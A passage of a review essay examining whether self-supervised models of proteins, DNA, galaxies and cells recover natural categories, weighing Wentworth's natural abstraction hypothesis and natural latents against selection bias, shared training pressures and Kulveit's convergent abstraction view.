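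It remains unclear what the shared neighbourhoods reflect. In 21 pairs of models, agreement fell when Borrell and colleagues removed the directions that their probes had used, but not when they removed random directions, which suggests that physical properties contribute. But when Duraphe and colleagues removed everything that a linear fit could attribute to brightness, colour and redshift, about 97% of the overlap remained. Some of this remaining overlap may have little to do with a galaxy's physics, because images from both telescopes share a viewing angle and can include the same bright star nearby on the sky. Spectra contain far less of this information, which is another reason to give more weight to the match between spectra and images.

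### Shared data, shared architecture and shared inputs

Models may also agree because they learned from the same examples. Among the materials models, Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data mattered more than network design on familiar structures. The embeddings of one model with the eSEN design were closer to those of a model with a different design trained on the same data than to those of another eSEN model trained on different data. On unfamiliar molecules, models with the same design grouped together instead. Both kinds of agreement can arise without a natural category. A researcher would need to know how many different data sets and designs were used for ten agreeing models before counting them as ten pieces of evidence.

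Developers' preferences can also make models alike. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often want AI systems to perform as people do and favour designs that run well on existing hardware. Both preferences could make models converge on human-like representations even if other good representations exist.

Agreement also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, a 2026 paper on the Platonic hypothesis, notes that an embedding depends on both the model and the data it receives, so the models alone are unlikely to explain their agreement. For example, if a set of proteins contains some very short and some very long chains, two models that record little except length will have many neighbours in common.

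Shuffling destroys every link between the two models' embeddings of an object, so a score above the shuffled level shows only that some link exists. Two untrained networks would probably also score above that level, judging by the results from random protein networks. A stronger baseline would be the agreement between untrained copies of the two models, or between each model and a few simple measurements such as length or brightness.

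The DNA models Evo 2 and GenomeOcean differ in more ways than most pairs. Evo 2 reads single letters and was trained mostly on the genomes of identified species. GenomeOcean reads runs of several letters and was trained on 645 billion letters of DNA collected from lakes, oceans, soils, Antarctic water and the human body, much of it from unidentified microbes. Wu found a linear match between their embeddings, meaning that weighted sums of one model's numbers can largely reproduce the other's. Wu concludes that both models have learned a real structure that constrains all genomes.

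Shared training examples are a weaker explanation for the agreement here, but DNA composition is still a strong one. Wu also tested how well GenomeOcean separates DNA fragments from ten microbial species, using clusters on two-dimensional maps. GenomeOcean's embeddings gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for counts of four-letter DNA words and 0.31 for an untrained copy of the model. Training clearly helped, but the model did only slightly better than the word counts.

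To check whether composition explains the match, researchers could fit one map that predicts Evo 2's embeddings from the word counts and another that predicts them from GenomeOcean's embeddings, then test both on new DNA. If GenomeOcean's embeddings predicted Evo 2's much better than the word counts did, the two models would share something beyond composition.

Even that would not show what the shared structure represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from similar embeddings, and says the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger account of what determines an embedding's content. It suggests looking at how models use their representations in tasks. The redshift test is one such check, and the models' agreement about neighbours did not carry over to the prediction.

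## The case for natural abstractions, premise by premise

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis would explain why models trained without labels recover human categories. According to the hypothesis, the categories exist in the world and any good learner finds them. A model's recovery of a human category supports the hypothesis only if five premises are true. Researchers can check three of them with better baselines, labels and training data. The other two concern how researchers choose the categories they test and why learners agree, and few studies have examined either.

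### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three parts: abstractability (for most systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that matters far away), human compatibility (people already use these summaries as concepts) and convergence (many kinds of learner arrive at them). Abstractability could be true without the other two. There might be many possible short summaries, with each learner settling on a different one, or learners might agree on summaries that people have never used. A match between one model and one set of human labels is evidence about only two learners, the model and the people. It also doesn't show that the category contains all the information that matters far away. For example, a model can recover Hubble's galaxy classes, but a galaxy's pull on its neighbours depends on its mass, which its class doesn't specify.

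Abstractability is the easiest claim to defend. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that something like abstractability must often hold for science to work as it does. An astronomer can predict a planet's orbit from the mass and position of its star without tracking the star's gas.

In a 2024 post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth and David Lorell use word learning as evidence for convergence. People usually work out what "dog" means from one to five examples, although there are astronomically many possible rules for sorting pictures into dogs and non-dogs. They must therefore have already narrowed down the candidates by looking at the world, and different people must have arrived at similar candidates. This is good evidence that humans converge, but humans also have very similar brains.

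### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace the loose idea of a summary with an exact definition. A latent variable is a quantity that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain its observations. If a system has two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, a latent $\Lambda$ is natural when

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

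The equation on the left, called mediation, means that for a learner who knows $\Lambda$, neither part helps to predict the other. The condition on the right, called redundancy, means that either part alone reveals $\Lambda$ completely. Here $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after a learner has seen $X_1$.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Two well-separated regions give almost the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one region does not help predict the motion in the other. Three flips of a biased coin have no natural latent, because the coin's bias explains why the flips are related but one flip is not enough to reveal it. With 1,000 flips divided into two batches of 500, the bias becomes a good approximate natural latent.

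The definition matters because of a theorem about two learners who make the same predictions but may explain them differently. If each part of a system reveals some quantity on its own, any latent that fully explains how the parts are related must also determine that quantity, because it has to account for everything the parts share. Wentworth and Lorell prove that when one learner's latent explains the relation, the other learner's latent is guaranteed to determine it only if it is natural. The other learner could use the whole of $X_1$ or the whole of $X_2$ as its explanation, so only information that each part contains is certain to be in every explanation.

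The theorem tolerates small errors. If the other learner's latent $\Lambda'$ leaves $\epsilon_m$ bits of the relation unexplained, and each part leaves at most $\epsilon_r$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$, then

$$H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda') \le \epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_r$$

### A protein family read from half a chain

Suppose a data set contains two equally common protein families, A and B, and a researcher cuts every protein in half. Each half has 25 informative positions. At each of these, members of A have glycine with probability 0.8 and members of B with probability 0.2, independently of the other positions. Family membership then meets the mediation condition exactly, because once a learner knows which family a protein belongs to, the glycines in one half do not help predict those in the other.

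Whether the family meets the redundancy condition depends on how much of the chain counts as a part. A single position points to the wrong family 20% of the time and leaves 0.72 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. A majority vote over the 25 positions in one half is wrong about once in 2,700 proteins and leaves less than 0.005 bits. The family is therefore a poor natural latent over single amino acids but a very good one over halves.

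The theorem implies that any latent that fully explains how the two halves are related leaves at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the family. This gives a mathematical reason to expect masked prediction to recover families, because a model that fills gaps in one half using the other has to use what the halves share. But the theorem covers only which information a latent contains, not how a network arranges it, so it does not predict that families will form clusters. It is therefore compatible with ESM-2's embeddings, which contain family information but cluster poorly.

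The guarantee also covers quantities that researchers would rather exclude. A bacterial genome's GC content can be determined from either half of the genome, so any full explanation of how the halves are related must determine GC content. A DNA model that tracked composition instead of descent would still have found something that we would expect other learners to find.

### Where real families fall short

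Real proteins violate the mediation condition because positions in different halves can depend on each other within a family. If two such positions have opposite charges in 95% of a family's members, as in the earlier example of coevolution, knowing one can give a learner who already knows the family 0.71 bits of information about the other. Recent common ancestry has the same effect. Wentworth and Lorell note that closely related dogs can resemble each other in ways that the general properties of dogs do not explain. Closely related proteins likewise share unusual letters in both halves. A latent that made the halves independent would have to include subfamilies, so it would be more detailed than the family that curators named.

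Redundancy can also fail. Many proteins contain several domains, so the family signature may lie entirely in one half of the chain.

Even without these complications, noise would rule out an exact match. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of two observers who see the same random bit. If noise replaces one observer's bit with a random one 1% of the time, the observers can no longer be certain of agreeing on anything informative. The information they share exactly falls from 1 bit to 0, although each observer's bit still provides 0.955 bits of information about the other's.

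Discrete categories can be much better natural latents than positions on a continuum. According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), someone who estimates a die's bias from one long run of rolls can learn about half a bit more from a second run of the same length, however long the runs are, because doubling the data halves the variance. But uncertainty about which of two distinct families a protein belongs to falls towards zero as the amount of data grows. By this standard, the broad families of neurons are better candidates than the graded types within them, and zebra finch syllables are better candidates than mouse calls.

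The family's general profile, meaning the typical amino acids at each position, could also be a natural latent. In Wentworth and Lorell's version for dogs, the parts are large random sets of dogs, and each set reveals roughly the same general properties, including a consensus genome. Readers of the 2024 post objected that this is circular, because collecting a set of dogs requires already having the concept of a dog. Wentworth and Lorell answer that clustering algorithms work out a group's members and properties together, and that only a few combinations fit the data. This answers the circularity objection but doesn't settle which properties to measure.

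Another reader pointed out that "grey dog with three legs" is a natural latent over the set of grey dogs with three legs. Many other contrived categories would qualify too, so the theory also has to explain which natural latents a learner will pick up.

A further difficulty is that the theorem assumes both learners make the same predictions, which models trained on different data never quite do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes two learners who expect to receive a copy of a million-bit message. One is almost certain that the copy will be perfect, the other that it will be random, and each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$. About 50 bits of evidence would switch either learner to the other's view, yet one has a natural latent of a million bits and the other has an empty one. Two learners can therefore be close by this standard measure and still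 have very different natural latents. The example does not show that two protein models trained on similar databases would differ as much, because these learners disagree about something fundamental.

In the announcement of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell also reported finding a fatal flaw in a proof that any system with an approximate natural latent that involves randomness also has one that doesn't. It is therefore less clear how often the simplest form of the guarantee applies.

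### From a recovery to a natural abstraction

The recovery studies did not measure mediation or redundancy, so they support the hypothesis only through a longer argument. For a particular category, its premises are:

1. The match beats fair baselines.
2. People did not draw the label from the same data in the same way.
3. Human choices in training did not supply the category.
4. Researchers did not test the category because it was likely to succeed.
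5. What learners share reflects the world and not only shared pressures.

If all five premises hold, the category is probably a natural abstraction. This standard is demanding, because a recovery with an independent 80% chance of meeting each premise would have only a 33% chance of meeting them all.

Many claims about single-cell models already fail against fair baselines. In one benchmark, ordinary principal component analysis outranked 12 of 13 models. Recovering cell types is also weaker evidence for natural categories because most cell-type labels came from running clustering programs on gene activity, the same kind of data the models train on. Species labels for animal sounds rest largely on evidence other than the sounds. Human influence on training is clearest with galaxies, where researchers push a model towards shape by randomly changing the colours of training images. Masked protein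 models involve less of this influence, although people still chose which proteins to include.

### How researchers choose what to test

Some matches are luck. Suppose a useless category, one unrelated to anything in a model's embeddings, still passes a test 5% of the time. If researchers try 20 such categories, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If they report only the category that passed, readers cannot distinguish their result from that of a team that tried one category and succeeded.

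Searching through a network's layers has a similar effect. If researchers tested one useless category on each of ESM-1b's 33 layers, and the layers were independent, the category would have an 82% chance of passing on at least one layer. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Trying several clustering settings for each layer would raise it again.

Researchers can correct for luck if they record every attempt. If they test 20 categories and set a threshold that a useless category passes only 0.25% of the time, the risk that at least one useless category passes returns to about 5%. They can also repeat the entire search on shuffled data, as Gröger and colleagues did when comparing pairs of models.

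However, luck cannot explain the strongest recoveries. ESM-2 placed about half of the tested protein domains next to a member of the right family, even though there were hundreds of families. A more serious problem is that researchers tend to test categories they already expect a model to find.

Suppose scientists use 200 categories for proteins, and a model's embeddings recover 20 of them. Researchers test ten of the 200 that seem promising and find that eight are recovered. They report a success rate of 80%, but ten categories chosen at random would have produced about one success. All eight recoveries are genuine, so tests with shuffled labels and held-out data would not expose the selection bias. The 80% rate therefore would not show that the model generally divides proteins as scientists do.

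Researchers can favour categories that models are likely to recover without intending to. They use the labels that exist, and labels exist mainly for categories that people managed to recognise, often in the same kind of data. Protein families, for example, leave such strong traces in sequences that biologists could find them with simple programs. A failed recovery is also harder to publish, unless the failure is surprising.

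A fixed list of categories gives a better idea of the true success rate. For example, no layer of ESM-2 had features matching more than 33% of the Swiss-Prot concepts on Simon and Zou's list. That is impressive for a model trained without labels, but much more modest than a map of neatly separated families suggests. Even this list contains only concepts that curators considered worth recording.

Most studies also don't test how well a model's clusters match alternative categories with the same number and sizes of groups. Suppose the clusters match 900 protein families with an adjusted Rand index of 0.30. If they matched 900 groups based on source organism with an index of 0.28, the result would not show that the model had recovered families in particular. The alternative categories have to reflect some real property, because random groups would be too easy to beat. Cells, for example, can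 be grouped by the laboratory that processed them, and on one set of pancreas cells Geneformer's embeddings matched those groups better than they matched cell types.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that scientists kept the categories that predicted new facts, so their choice was not arbitrary. For example, a protein's family helps predict its function, and neuron families based on gene activity also differed in shape and electrical behaviour. If natural abstractions are the summaries that predict distant facts, categories that have survived such testing are the best candidates, and researchers are right to examine them first.

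This is a good reason to take established categories seriously, but it supports some more than others. People also keep categories because they are easy to see or because old catalogues use them. Astronomers still distinguish ellipticals from lenticulars, although measurements of stellar motion suggest that a different division would be more meaningful. Much of the support in the reply also comes from later discoveries rather than from the model. If those discoveries have already shown that a category is useful, a model that recovers it shows only that another learner can find it.

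The reply suggests a useful experiment, which is to compare how well models recover abandoned classifications and the ones that replaced them. Abandoned classifications are good for this comparison because experts once took them seriously and they often cover the same objects as their replacements. For example, biologists used to group many bacteria by shape. If scientists tend to select categories that match natural abstractions, models should recover the replacements better, even when both classifications have the same number of groups.

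### Whether agreement comes from the world

Learners may form similar abstractions because they face similar problems. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, develops this idea in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) by analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) have similar bodies despite very different ancestors, because all of them needed to swim fast without wasting energy. But that body shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different from sharks. Kulveit expects learners to form similar abstractions when their data, goals and limits are similar, and some of that agreement to disappear when these change.

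Kulveit accepts that the world helps determine which abstractions learners form. All physical learners have limited resources and so benefit from compression, and describing an apple as one object takes far fewer resources than tracking its roughly $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom. Kulveit would expect aliens to discover arithmetic and approximate objects. But Kulveit rejects the inference that an abstraction is a feature of the world because similar learners agree on it.

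An ordinary image classifier agrees with people about normal photographs, but a change that looks like faint noise to a person can make it classify an apple as a toaster. Kulveit describes an experiment in which researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could understand, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. The more human-like categories therefore depended on the classifier's design as well as on the photographs.

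Scientific models share much more than a need to compress data. Protein models use overlapping databases, similar networks and often the same training task. Among materials models, shared training data made embeddings more similar. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current AI systems converge on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories". That description fits models trained on telescope surveys and sequence databases particularly well.

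One reader of Kulveit's post replied that the important pressures are nearly universal, since all learners need to predict well and to save time and memory. If those two pressures are enough to produce an abstraction, it hardly matters whether anyone calls it convergent or natural. The same reader conceded that if learners must have more in common than these pressures, the natural abstraction hypothesis is too weak to be interesting. Experiments could then partly settle the disagreement by testing how different two learners can be before they stop forming the same abstractions.

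Before they see the results, defenders of the hypothesis have to specify which differences between systems should matter. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two otherwise identical systems, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera. If only the first developed a concept of blue, few people would count this against the hypothesis, because the second never received the relevant data. That is reasonable, but if defenders can excuse every disagreement this way, no result could count against the hypothesis.

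Other readers raised the familiar problem that clusters depend on how similarity is measured. Kulveit's hypothesis can allow for this, because learners might use similar measures for contingent reasons, but the natural abstraction hypothesis seems to require a privileged measure.

A defender answered that information theory removes the need for a preferred measure of distance. If dots come from two overlapping sources, and someone smoothly stretches the picture until no clusters are visible, the shortest description of the dots still refers to two sources. Natural latents don't depend on a distance measure either, because rescaling the numbers within one part of a system changes distances, and therefore clusters, but not the information in that part.

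The definition still depends on how a learner divides the system into parts. Splitting a protein chain in half is an obvious choice, but there is no equally obvious way to divide the 20,000 genes whose activity describes a cell.

Kulveit's explanation is enough to explain most of the recoveries, because the models and their data were so similar. It less easily explains agreement between very different observations, such as galaxy images and spectra, or a feature that spans unrelated protein families, such as ESM-C's apparent feature for the nucleophilic elbow. These results are the kind of evidence that the stronger hypothesis needs, but they do not refute Kulveit, who expects some abstractions to converge widely.

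### Tests that would separate the explanations

Several experiments could separate these explanations.

| Test | Expected if the category is a natural abstraction | Expected if choices or shared pressures explain the match |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the categories, layer and settings in advance | Recovery remains strong | Recovery weakens |
| Add rival categories of equal size | The established category wins consistently | Rivals often do as well |
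| Change the data, network and training task | The same groups appear | Groups change with the training |
| Check the model's own groups with a new measurement | New groups differ in ways nobody used to find them | New groups differ only in the original data |

The test with rivals can be small. Researchers could choose ten established categories, pair each with a rival and publish the list before training or examining a model. If both kinds were equally easy to recover, the established categories would win at least nine of the ten comparisons only about 1% of the time. Shared pressures could still explain such a result, so researchers would need to repeat the test on models trained on different data and tasks.

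Checking a model's own groups avoids having to choose a human category. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes one way to obtain such groups from the language models BERT and ELMo. The researchers trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question by first assigning each input to one of several unnamed subclasses. Some of the resulting subclasses matched known categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others, such as large and small numbers, were not among the standard labels. The researchers still chose the yes-or-no question, and a version for scientific data would need a further measurement to show that the new subclasses matter.

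The discovery of archaea is an example of a successful confirmation. In 1977, Carl Woese and George Fox compared RNA fragments from many microbes and found that the methane-producing ones were about as different from ordinary bacteria as they were from plants and animals. Biochemists soon found that these microbes also build their membranes from chemically different lipids, a trait Woese and Fox had not used to define the group. However, Woese and Fox had used a simple similarity score, not a trained model.

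Among the more recent results, Sainburg and colleagues' Bengalese finch clusters come closest. Their program formed the clusters from sound alone, yet the clusters also helped to predict syllable order. This confirms the clusters, though the syllable order came from the same recordings as the sounds, and the program was a mapping method rather than a self-supervised model. Laboratory assays agreed with some of ESM-2's features for protein function, but researchers had selected those features by matching them with existing annotations.

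TranscriptFormer's placement of sponge cells would be a better test, because it conflicts with the names people gave those cells. Biologists could stimulate choanocytes and "neuroid" cells and measure whether they respond electrically or release signalling molecules. If the choanocytes behaved more like neurons than the neuroid cells did, measurements the model never received would support its grouping over the human one.
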